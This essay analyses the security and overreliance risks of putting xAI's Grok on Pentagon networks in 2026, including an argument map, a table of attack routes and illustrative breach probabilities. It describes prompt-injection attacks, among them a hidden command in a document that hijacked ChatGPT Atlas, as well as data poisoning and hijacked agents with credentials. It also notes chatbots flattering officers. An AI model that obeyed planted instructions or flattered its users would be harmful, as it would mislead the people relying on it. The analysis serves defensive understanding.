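# Security and Overreliance Risks of Grok on Classified Pentagon Networks: The Case Made in January 2026

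## Grok and the Pentagon's networks: what was announced and what followed

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. Like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, it runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer text. Most people use it on X, Musk's social network. In 2026 it also became a tool of the US military. On 12 January of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, and that the leading AI models would soon run on all of the department's networks, including classified ones.

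Several names changed during the year, which makes the record confusing. By July, Musk's rocket company SpaceX included xAI, according to Senator Warren's office in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, calls Grok's operator SpaceXAI, and the military version is called "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". The Pentagon is still legally the Department of Defense, but President Trump rebranded it the Department of War in a 2025 executive order, and its press office now publishes as the War Department.

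### Networks, impact levels and a model cut off from the internet

Most Pentagon work is unclassified and runs on networks that reach the public internet through guarded gateways. A cloud service on those networks needs a rating on the department's Impact Level scale, which sorts hosting environments by how sensitive their data may be. GenAI.mil is rated Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest authorization for non-public, sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An IL5 system can hold a personnel file or a draft contract, but not classified material such as a secret war plan.

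SIPRNet carries Secret material and JWICS carries Top Secret material. Neither network connects to the public internet. The cloud rating for Secret data is IL6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Special Access Programs are compartments closed even to most people with a Top Secret clearance.

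Grok was not built for classified networks. When someone asks it a question on X, the question travels over the internet to a data centre that xAI controls. The model runs there, may look up recent posts or web pages, and returns a reply. xAI has the only working copy, can see how people use it, and can change it the same day if something goes wrong.

On SIPRNet or JWICS that arrangement is impossible. Someone has to install a copy of the model on servers inside the network, and after that, anything new has to reach it through a controlled transfer. When xAI fixes a problem in the public Grok, the classified copy keeps the problem until someone brings the fix over. Engineers without a clearance cannot look at the logs. The classified copy has no live access to the web or X, unless the Pentagon imports that material. xAI seems to have expected these limits. When it opened its government business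 in July 2025, it promised custom models for "classified and other restricted environments", with support from engineers who hold clearances, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

The separation keeps outsiders from typing into the model and keeps secret questions from reaching the company, but outside material still gets in. Much of an intelligence network's purpose is to bring in intercepted messages, captured documents and foreign news.

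GenAI.mil is more open by design. At its launch, the War Department advertised that Gemini checked its answers against Google Search. For Grok, it promised "real-time global insights from the X platform". It is unclear whether that live feed arrived with Grok. The launch features quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* are reasoning modes, workspaces, saved projects and reusable "playbooks", with no mention of X.

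### GenAI.mil and how many people use it

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. Staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI" and included a link, and Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that people in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Hegseth's message to the workforce made clear that the pop-up was genuine. He expected every member of the department to log in and use AI daily, and Lopez quotes him as writing that "it should be your teammate".

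In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million of those seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began, most of them on in-house models from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory.

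Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a top official's figure that contradicts Mazol's, since the portal cannot have had more users in one week than in its whole life. Mazol's figure is probably out of date. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total as Mazol at the start of July, and growth is unlikely to have stopped for the whole summer after the portal passed 1.3 million users around the beginning of May. None of these counts separates Grok's users from Gemini's, and they mostly reflect Gemini use because Gemini was the only model on the portal until the last day of August.

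The Pentagon also counts agents, meaning AI systems that use tools and credentials to take actions rather than only answer questions. Harper cites an official who said earlier in 2026 that the workforce had made 100,000 of them on the portal. By 1 May the War Department was claiming hundreds of thousands in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. But an official who uses the portal told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that it had no programming interface, no way to build agents and no AI inside the inbox. The same official pays for Claude at home and gets four hours of office work done there in 20 minutes. The Pentagon's tally may include saved instructions for repeated chores, which this official would not call agents. The difference matters for security because a program with somebody's credentials can do much more damage than a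 chat window.

### What Hegseth said on 12 January 2026

Hegseth spoke at Starbase, the SpaceX site in South Texas, after an introduction by Musk. Later accounts often merge two of his statements. In the first, according to the War Department's official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he named the next company to join GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal: "that is Grok from xAI, which will go live later this month".

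He then promised more broadly that the department would "very soon" have "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network", but he gave no date and named no model. Anyone listening would have assumed that Grok was among them, since he was standing next to Musk on a SpaceX stage, but he did not say that Grok would be on SIPRNet or JWICS in January.

The rest of the speech concerned the data such a model could reach. Hegseth complained that legal and bureaucratic barriers had left too much military data "stranded" in separate databases, and he ordered the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to "make all appropriate data available" across the department's systems "for AI exploitation". The heads of the services and other components had 30 days to submit catalogues of their data. Any refusal of a data request had to be reported to the chief technology officer within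 seven days, and Hegseth said of those refusing that "they better have a good justification". He gave a similar order for data from the department's intelligence agencies. Those who kept blocking access risked reassignment, dismissal or loss of funds.

Hegseth did not define "appropriate" in the speech, but he fairly clearly wanted fewer barriers between databases, with the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep one. A model can leak or garble any files it can search, and Hegseth was asking for models that could search far more than one office's files. In the same speech, he attacked delays in testing and security approval.

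He also said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this was a jab at Anthropic, then in contract talks with the Pentagon. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* also covered the worldwide anger in the preceding days over Grok's sexualised images of real people. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about it.

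### The order of events

The dates run as follows.

- 14 July 2025: xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got contracts with the same ceiling. Mathews describes the purpose as developing agent workflows in a "variety of mission areas".
- 9 December 2025: GenAI.mil opened, with Gemini.
- 22 December 2025: The Pentagon and xAI agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil at IL5. The War Department gave "early 2026" as the target. xAI mentioned "critical mission use cases" as well as office work, and wrote of general availability at IL5 as something still to come.
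- 12 January 2026: Hegseth gave the speech at Starbase.
- 23 February 2026: A defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for the use of Grok in classified systems, as reported in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).
- Late February 2026: OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified environments, with limits that it set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*.
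- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7, and added Oracle some hours later.
- 31 August 2026: Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil went live on GenAI.mil.
- 10 September 2026: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

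xAI had its classified agreement within six weeks of the speech, but the GenAI.mil launch promised for "later this month" came on 31 August, more than seven months after the speech. One would expect the unclassified launch to come first, since a portal for paperwork looks like the natural place to find out how a new model behaves before it is allowed near secrets. Signing the agreement did not put Grok into classified use, and the Pentagon may have tested the model in ways it did not publicise. But mass use on GenAI.mil cannot have been part of the case for the February deal, because Grok had not yet launched there.

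Grok's delay on GenAI.mil is weak evidence of a problem specific to xAI, because ChatGPT was delayed too. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February, but it did not become available there until the same Monday in August as Grok.

The hurry to put Grok on classified networks came from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and insisted on bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products off national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge in California found the designation unlawful, though a second case was still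 before the appeals court in Washington.

Michael drew a broader lesson from the quarrel, telling reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. He said the lead among AI companies changes every month, so the Pentagon could get stuck with a model that had fallen behind. That is a fair point about supply, and it would hold even if Anthropic had agreed to all the Pentagon's terms. But using several models also means that each must be installed, updated and checked, where previously only one was.

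### Was Grok running on classified networks in January?

Some accounts imply that Grok was already on the Pentagon's classified networks, or was about to be. IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026), citing Fox Business, reported that Hegseth announced Grok and Gemini would go onto all classified and unclassified military networks "this month". The article applies the date he gave for GenAI.mil to his separate statement about the other networks.

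The evidence suggests that Grok was not yet running on classified networks at the time of the speech. xAI's agreement with the Pentagon for GenAI.mil then covered IL5, which excludes classified data. Six weeks after the speech, Axios reported that Claude had "up to now" been the only model available in the systems for the most sensitive work, and defense officials conceded that replacing it would be very difficult. In mid-March, *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, still referred to a "reported decision" to give xAI access, made despite warnings from other federal agencies.

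The Axios article lists Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT as available in the military's unclassified systems in February, though neither Grok nor ChatGPT had launched on GenAI.mil by then. Small groups may have had access by some other route, perhaps under the July 2025 contracts, or the writers may have mistaken the announcements for actual availability. The August date for the portal is well supported, since DefenseScoop, Fortune and the Pentagon's own news service all give it.

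It is harder to determine when Grok started on classified networks. The Washington Examiner's article on the May agreements, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), reported that OpenAI and SpaceX tools had already been used in "military scenarios", without saying which ones or on what network. Breaking Defense reported the same day that the eight companies now had approval for IL6 and IL7, that some of them were still settling contract details, and that the Pentagon had not said when their models would be available.

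The best evidence of actual use comes from Michael in September. He said all work on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir military data and intelligence platform through which Claude had first reached classified networks, had moved off Anthropic "months ago". Its users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude, he said, and found Grok "way faster than both of them". People can only compare the speed of a model they have used, so at least some Maven users had Grok by early September. Michael is promoting the switch, and speed is a limited merit in a system that analyses intelligence, but he had no obvious reason to invent users.

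Less than two weeks later, Mazol described the wider rollout as still to come, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and Special Access Programs. The two remarks are compatible. Michael was describing models inside one platform, which more than 100,000 people use, according to another of Harper's reports that week. Mazol seems to have meant general access, like that provided by GenAI.mil on unclassified networks. Neither official gave the date Grok first answered a question on a classified network, the classified networks where it now runs, the version, or the number of people who use it there.

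Those September remarks appear to be the latest official account as of early December 2026. They indicate that Grok is open to about three million people for unclassified work and that some Maven users have it, but that general access on the Secret and Top Secret networks is only planned. Michael predicted that the last of the Anthropic work would finish at the end of September and that the Washington court would rule within a month or two. Senator Warren's office complained in July that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for any of the companies on its classified networks.

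## The argument of January 2026, premise by premise

In January 2026 the critics were objecting to a plan, since Grok was not yet on GenAI.mil and was probably not on any classified network either. One critic, an editor at the cybersecurity news site Cybernews, argued in an op-ed that every new access point, meaning a place where people, documents or other software can reach an AI system, gives adversaries another way to trick or poison the system. The op-ed's other two claims were that xAI has few people working on safety and that personnel may trust answers that are confident but wrong.

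Those claims are not enough to make a case for keeping Grok off classified networks. An adversary gains very little by tricking a chatbot if someone catches the bad answer or if the answer concerned something trivial. Armed forces also accept risk from almost everything they use. The argument therefore needs more premises. The full version runs roughly as follows, with the first three premises taken from the op-ed.

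1. Putting Grok on a network adds places where an adversary can trick or poison an AI system.
2. xAI has few people working on safety, so its model probably has more undetected faults than a rival's.
3. Personnel will sometimes believe Grok when it is confidently wrong.
4. The Pentagon's own controls will not make up for what xAI has missed.
5. Some of the resulting errors and leaks will affect decisions that matter.
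6. The benefits of having Grok there do not outweigh the risk.

Someone who rejects only the premise about benefits can still conclude that using Grok on classified networks carries serious risk. That premise matters for the further conclusion that the Pentagon should not use it there.

The staffing premise also includes the inference that a small team will produce a faultier model. This is plausible but does not necessarily follow, because a small team can copy defences that others have published and a large team can spend its time on problems the Pentagon doesn't have.

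### The unstated premises

Some of the Pentagon's controls do not depend on xAI, so the small size of xAI's safety team does not weaken them. Only people with clearances can type into a model on SIPRNet or JWICS, and administrators can limit which files the model may open.

Other controls depend on somebody taking the time to check, and Hegseth wanted those checks to go faster. In the Starbase speech he listed test and evaluation among the barriers to AI, along with "authority to operate", the security authorization a system needs to run on a network. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon would now treat such barriers "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". His 9 January strategy memo to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026) provided for a Barrier Removal Board to carry out this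 policy. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It may never have waived anything for Grok. But faults that a vendor misses matter most when the buyer isn't looking for them either, so the memo made the premise about controls easier to believe.

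Whether errors reach important decisions depends on what people use the model for. Most of the department's work is routine, and a wrong answer in a draft memo might waste an hour of someone's time. But one project in the strategy would put AI agents into battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", as quoted in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

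By June this was more than an aim. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), published in The Hill, describes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley credited the government version of Grok with enabling US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many people presumably worked in parallel, and planners may have drawn up much of the list beforehand, so the figure doesn't show that anyone approved a strike in three minutes. But it leaves little doubt that Grok's errors could matter.

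Stanley had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because the government was using his statement to protect an xAI data centre near Memphis from an NAACP lawsuit alleging illegal air pollution. "Enabled" could mean anything from choosing targets to formatting reports. But he was under oath, and targeting in a war is almost certainly classified work. If he was right, Grok was in classified use by mid-June at the latest, about three months before Emil Michael compared its speed with Claude's and ChatGPT's.

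### Which claims count against Grok in particular

Most of the numbered argument would also apply to Gemini or ChatGPT. Marine Corps Times described an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI-based browser, in which a researcher hid commands in a Google Docs file about horses. When a user asked for an analysis of the file, the chatbot replied "Trust No AI". Another researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that may have let attackers steal data, including emails. In September, Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* repeated the access-point argument about the Pentagon's use of commercial AI as a whole. Each added system, whoever makes it, gives an intruder more integrations, credentials and stored knowledge to probe.

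The worry about misplaced trust is just as general. Even when commenting in March on the news that Grok had classified access, Cybernews's chief editor, Jurgita Lapienytė, was talking about AI at large. *US Pentagon Approved Grok AI for Military Operations* (Harris, 2026) quotes her calling AI "very dangerous when unsupervised" and warning that it could shift personal responsibility in military operations.

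An adversary might trick a language model, and an officer might believe it too readily, but both risks also applied to Claude, which was already on classified networks in January. Anyone who accepted those risks with Claude needs the claim about xAI's staffing, or some other fact about xAI, to object to Grok. Someone who objected to Claude as well is consistent, but their objection is to language models on classified networks, and Hegseth's choice of supplier is secondary.

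The access-point claim also depends on whether Grok is added alongside existing models or replaces one. In January the Pentagon was planning to add it, which would increase the number of access points. If Grok takes over work that Claude used to do, that number may hardly change.

The general claims may still be relevant to the choice between models, because models may differ in how vulnerable they are to the same attack. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that several officials thought Grok more susceptible than other AI systems to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in what a model learns from or looks up. If the officials are right, one of the op-ed's general claims counts more heavily against Grok than against its rivals, regardless of how many people xAI employs.

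Running the same attacks and the same questions on each model would show how Grok compares with the others. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked Hegseth in February whether the department had done "a comprehensive review and comparison of Grok to other generative AI platforms". That was a better question than how many safety staff xAI has, because headcount is only an indirect measure of the model's quality, which the Pentagon could measure directly.

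A bare count of safety staff could also mislead in either direction, because some safety work matters less to the Pentagon than other work. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all "lifted their ordinary safeguards" for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Safety teams train models to refuse certain requests, and that training loses much of its value if the customer has it removed. But their work on making a model resist hidden instructions, or admit when it doesn't know something, is as valuable to the Pentagon as to anyone.

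### What the other critics objected to

Several other writers objected that month, though not all for the same reason. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to Grok itself. Common Dreams quoted him saying that a model with Grok's record of producing sexualised images of women and children without consent should not have access to classified or sensitive data. He argued that the government would put national security at risk by expanding the reach of a system that "cannot meet basic safety and integrity standards".

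Those images and the leaking of military secrets are less closely linked than Branch made them sound. Few people will ask for such pictures on SIPRNet, and a model that produces them won't necessarily leak war plans. But the episode is evidence about the company. xAI released a feature whose misuse was easy to foresee, so it may also have missed less obvious faults. On this reading, Branch's warning supports the op-ed's staffing claim, arguably better than a headcount does, because it concerns what xAI released.

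Wilkins raised a privacy complaint in *Grok Is Getting Access to Classified Military Networks*, an article for Futurism. Grok had given out ordinary people's home addresses and phone numbers, compiled from public sources, while other models refused. Futurism had also asked several chatbots for operational suggestions for a hypothetical invasion of Greenland, and only Grok provided them.

Both findings are specific to Grok, but neither applies straightforwardly to a classified network. There, what a user can extract ought to depend on which files the network lets the model open, and a model's tendency to refuse requests is a poor substitute for those permissions. Wilkins counted Grok's answer about Greenland as a fault, but planning hypothetical invasions is part of a military staff's job, so a Pentagon planner would probably count the other chatbots' refusals as the fault. Because the comparison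 used public chatbots, it is also weak evidence about versions with the safeguards lifted.

The Stack's *Pentagon to plug Grok into classified networks* put "prompt injection fears" in its subheading. In prompt injection, the trick in the horse document, a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The article also highlighted Hegseth's data order, which required catalogues within 30 days of "system interfaces, data assets, and access mechanisms across all classification levels". These catalogues amount to a directory of the systems and data that a hidden instruction might lead a model to. The concern is not specific to Grok, and The Stack wrote of Grok "and others".

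A week after the speech, Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, wrote about Gemini and language models in general in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), which hardly discusses Grok. He mentioned invented facts, the problem closest to the op-ed's claim about confident errors, but his more original worry was flattery. A chatbot gets only one side of a story and tends to agree with it. Burke thought senior officers were especially exposed because subordinates already tell them what they want to hear, and he cited an Army War College study that found Army senior leaders less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. His example was Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately" and encouraged his subordinates to use it for personal decisions too.

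Flattery is harder to guard against than a plain error. An officer can check a false date, but he is much less inclined to check an answer that praises his own plan, and he may have steered the model towards that answer by the way he asked. Burke wanted to keep the tools and train people to use them, perhaps with promotion points for junior enlisted people who took a course. He estimated that ChatGPT can take a piece of work from nothing to 70% in seconds, but that only someone who already knows the subject can use it to get from 95% to a finished product. If he is right, the people who stand to gain the most speed are also the least able to spot a mistake.

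Defense One objected to the strategy. The six-page document did not mention ethical use of AI, and it ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Hegseth did not cancel the Pentagon's long-stated preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomy in war, but Defense One feared that commanders would interpret it differently or ignore it. This objection applies equally to every vendor. It is relevant to the premise about the Pentagon's own controls because a rule that a person must stay in charge is one control that could stop a bad answer from leading to a bad strike.

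None of the op-ed's three claims about Grok addressed the interests of its owner, Elon Musk. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Hegseth in September 2025 that Musk was "gaining improper advantages from unique access to DOD data and information", according to Common Dreams. More safety research at xAI would not resolve that concern.

### The case for deployment

The Pentagon's best argument is that waiting is dangerous. In the strategy memo Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and Defense One, which was critical of the strategy, agreed that Russia and China were speeding up their own adoption. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Michael thought the department had historically used too little AI. On this reasoning, critics should weigh the risks of delay as well as those of deployment, because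 a year-long security review leaves troops without something their opponents may have. Even Naughton (2026), who is plainly not fond of Hegseth, wrote in *Guess who the US military just recruited?* that the speech was "surprisingly compelling" as an attack on the Pentagon's cosy relations with a handful of old defence contractors.

Stanley's figure for Iran is the most concrete benefit anyone has claimed for Grok so far. It also illustrates the critics' worry, because people have less time to doubt Grok when targets come faster.

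However, the argument from speed supports using AI in general, not Grok in particular. In January the Pentagon already had Claude on classified networks and Gemini on GenAI.mil, so the case for adding Grok rests on the benefit of having several suppliers. Semafor's *Pentagon adds Musk’s Grok to its AI arsenal* (2026) suggested that the decision had little to do with ideology, despite what Hegseth said on stage, and compared him to the many executives who invest in all the leading models because the technology keeps changing. This argument soon became stronger, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. The Pentagon was partly to blame for the quarrel, but it would have been in a bad position if no other company had been willing to accept its terms.

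Having several models could also reduce misplaced trust. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service in August, noted that users of GenAI.mil could now get "a first, second and third opinion". This helps if the models make different mistakes and people consult more than one. But the two additional models also give adversaries two more systems to attack, which slightly increases the security risk that the op-ed also describes.

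The Pentagon also held that the military should decide how to use AI, as it does with any other technology. Lawfare's *Is Claude Too Woke For War?* sets out this position. Lapienytė agreed with much of it, saying in March that the government shouldn't let any company dictate the terms of defence operations, but she objected to punishing a company for having safety rules.

Musk pitched Grok as an alternative to "woke AI". For the military, that means a planner who asks a lawful question should get a straight answer without a lecture. Hegseth's memo accordingly bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Grok itself has a problem by that standard. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead with new*, Heidy Khlaaf traced Grok's July 2025 praise of Hitler to a change xAI's team had made to the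 model's standing instructions to nudge it towards a particular view.

The last argument is that people will use AI whatever the Pentagon does, so it should give them an approved version. Burke's article contains good evidence for this. He found leaders across the armed forces using ChatGPT and similar tools for evaluations, awards and memos seven months before ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil. Some of them were probably pasting personnel matters into a commercial website. An official portal should reduce this improvising, but *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* (Collins, 2026) suggests that it doesn't end it. The article reported in late October that a contractor at Accenture had connected an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network and afterwards passed data to a website considered risky.

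This is a strong reason to put Grok or any other decent model on GenAI.mil, but a much weaker reason to put one on SIPRNet or JWICS, where users can't open a public chatbot.

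## Does each new access point widen the attack surface?

The op-ed's claim that each new access point widens the attack surface is close to true by definition. The usual wording comes from the glossary entry *attack surface* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency behind many federal computer security standards. A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker could try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" the system, so adding a point enlarges the set. Even a well-secured point is included, because the definition covers attempts whether or not they would succeed.

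A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attack succeed. NIST's definition includes weak procedures and internal controls, so an office where people share passwords has a vulnerability even if its software is perfect. Risk, as NIST defines it, combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. A Grok chat window on SIPRNet would be a point on the attack surface. If Grok tended to obey instructions hidden in documents, that would be a vulnerability. The risk would depend on how likely someone was to exploit the flaw and on what Grok could access.

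Critics of Grok sometimes conflate attack surface with vulnerability. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) quotes her concern that Grok's "apparent lack of adequate guardrails" could endanger the cybersecurity of classified systems. If she is right, weak guardrails are a vulnerability that makes each access point easier to exploit, but better guardrails would not reduce the number of access points Grok adds.

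NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI says the technology "expands the available attack surface" because it is itself open to prompt injection and data poisoning. A new printer or mail server also brings its own weaknesses, but AI's are harder to deal with. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), explains that AI's faults depend more on context and are harder to predict, confirm and diagnose than those of other software, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. An administrator can usually patch a mail server, but there may be no patch for a model's tendency to accept its input as true.

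### Routes into a model on a military network

A model on a military network has at least seven kinds of access point, and most of them remain even when the network is not connected to the internet.

| Route | How an adversary could use it | On a network cut off from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Steal a login, or recruit someone who has one | Remains, for insiders |
| Uploaded documents | Hide instructions or false claims in a file | Remains |
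| Connected databases | Tamper with records the model searches, or use the model to read them | Remains, with more valuable contents |
| Live feed from X | Post on X | Gone, unless staff import posts |
| Model updates | Tamper with a new version before it arrives | Remains, through a controlled transfer |
| Vendor staff | Recruit, impersonate or hack an engineer | Remains, for engineers with clearances |
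| Agents holding credentials | Hijack the agent and act with its permissions | Remains, but the agent cannot send data to the internet |

The live feed from X that the War Department promised in December 2025 could be the easiest access point for an outsider to exploit. An adversary needs only an X account to put something in the feed, whereas most of the other routes require a login, a file that somebody decides to open, or a way into a supplier. Gemini's link to Google Search has a similar weakness because anyone can publish a web page, but getting a page high in the search results usually takes longer than replying to a popular post. The feed is therefore the clearest example of an access point that Grok in particular would add, though it may never have become available.

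Isolating the network removes the live feed but gives less protection against text planted in documents. A foreign government can get text onto JWICS by writing something that American intelligence wants to steal. If that text contains hidden instructions for the model, the attack is what NIST's 2024 guidance calls an indirect prompt injection.

Isolation is much better at keeping data in than at keeping planted text out. On GenAI.mil, a hijacked model with web access might send a file to an outside website. SIPRNet has no connection to outside websites, so the attacker gets nothing back unless an insider or some other breach carries the file out. The attacker can still make the model omit a troop movement from a summary, but can't see whether the planted text worked. Those who say that isolation removes remote attackers are therefore mostly right about theft but only partly right about deception.

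Secrets can also leak from one part of an isolated network to another, even without a foreign adversary. Few people on JWICS are allowed to read everything stored there. A model that searches with wider permissions than its user has could show that person a file from a programme they aren't cleared for.

Each update transferred into the network gives an attacker a chance to smuggle something in, but a model that is never updated keeps its known faults. Using several models means more transfers. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, describes infrastructure for swapping between models from any developer, including "an open-source made-in-China model" if operators want one. Every swap brings in a product that somebody has to trust. *SAFE-AI*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for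 the US government, lists the unclear provenance of AI models among its supply-chain concerns.

Vendor staff also need access, at least to make repairs. Microsoft used "digital escorts" to oversee engineers who worked on systems holding the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and ProPublica found it difficult to know whether any of those engineers had ever carried out a cyberattack. Escorts are of little use unless they understand what the engineer is typing. xAI has promised engineers with their own clearances, which would avoid that weakness, though cleared engineers are also more valuable targets for bribery.

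Agents that hold credentials can do the most harm, but a language model on a classified network doesn't have to be that kind of agent. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude sat on top of existing software, appeared only in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment and had no connection to anything that could issue a weapon command. Grok would add few access points if it were installed the same way. On the unclassified side, the Pentagon wants agents to do more. In May, Defense One (2026) reported that Emil Michael considered the agentic tools on GenAI.mil a "tremendous success" and said people were using them to finish a two-week task in three hours.

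### How much risk do more routes add?

A simple calculation shows why security people worry about the number of routes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each route has a 2% chance per year of letting an adversary through, and that what happens on one route has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given route holds for the year is then 0.98. The chance that all *n* routes hold is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one fails is:

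1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

The total chance is 2% with one route, 5.9% with three, and 18.3% with ten. Each added route raises the total by slightly less than the one before, but even the tenth adds about 1.7 percentage points. If these assumptions were roughly right, the op-ed would be right that new access points increase the risk as well as the attack surface.

Treating the routes as independent is not very realistic, though, because they share parts. Ten chat windows may all run the same copy of Grok, and one flaw in it could open all of them. If that flaw were the only danger and had a 2% chance of being exploitable, the chance of at least one window failing would also be 2%, far below the 18.3% for independent routes. But all ten would fail together. If the routes were independent, the chance of all ten failing in the same year would be 0.02^10, or about one in 100 quadrillion. Ignoring shared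 flaws therefore overestimates the chance of some breach and enormously underestimates the chance of a breach everywhere.

Routes also differ in how easy they are to attack, so a count of access points doesn't show which one to close. Suppose nine of the ten have a 0.1% yearly chance of failing and the tenth has a 15% chance. The chance that at least one fails is then 15.8%. Closing the nine safer routes would lower it only to 15%, while closing the tenth would lower it to 0.9%.

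The formula also leaves out how much harm a breach does. If ten isolated chat windows each have a 2% chance per year of a breach that does one unit of damage, their combined expected damage is 0.2 units a year. If one agent has the same chance of a breach, but the breach does 100 units of damage because the agent holds an administrator's credentials, its expected damage is 2 units a year. These numbers are also invented, but in many real systems the agent is probably the larger risk. A false instruction in a document can make a chat window give a bad answer, but it may lead an agent that reads the same document to change records or copy files.

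An agent also connects sources and systems that used to be separate. If it reads from five sources and can act on four systems, there are 20 possible paths from text an adversary wrote to a system the Pentagon relies on. A sixth source would add four more paths, though the person adding it may think of it as one more access point.

### The order to catalogue and open the data

Hegseth's January data order affects how much data any model could reach. He demanded catalogues covering systems at every classification level. A news story carried by the public radio station WYSU described Grok's arrival as part of a broader push to feed the military's data to AI.

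A catalogue is separate from the data it lists, and an order covering every classification level does not necessarily put secret files on an unclassified network. Cataloguing can even improve security, because administrators cannot set sensible permissions on databases they don't know exist, and a large organisation is likely to have some.

An intruder normally has to spend time working out what a network contains and how to get at it, but one who steals a catalogue of its data can skip much of that work. Besides cataloguing, Hegseth's order called for the data to be made available for AI and required officials to justify any refusal. An official who thought it dangerous to combine two databases that were harmless separately would have had to argue for keeping them apart.

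Pentagon officials have warned that models could combine unclassified information and produce classified information by accident, according to Foreign Policy in Focus. In 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the former National Security Agency hacker Jake Williams gives the example of hazardous materials. Their location may be unclassified, and so may the weaknesses of the building that stores them, but together the two facts could reveal something that ought to be classified. An analyst might take days to put such facts together from separate archives, but a model with access to both could do it in one answer, even for a user who never meant to ask for a secret.

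The damage from a hijacked session depends heavily on Grok's permissions. If Grok searches with the permissions of the person asking, an attacker who hijacks the session can reach only what that person could already open. If Grok has its own account that can read everything in the catalogue, an attacker may be able to reach all of it through any user's session. The first arrangement is safer but more irritating to use, because the model will often fail to find things. An order that treats barriers as a problem encourages the second.

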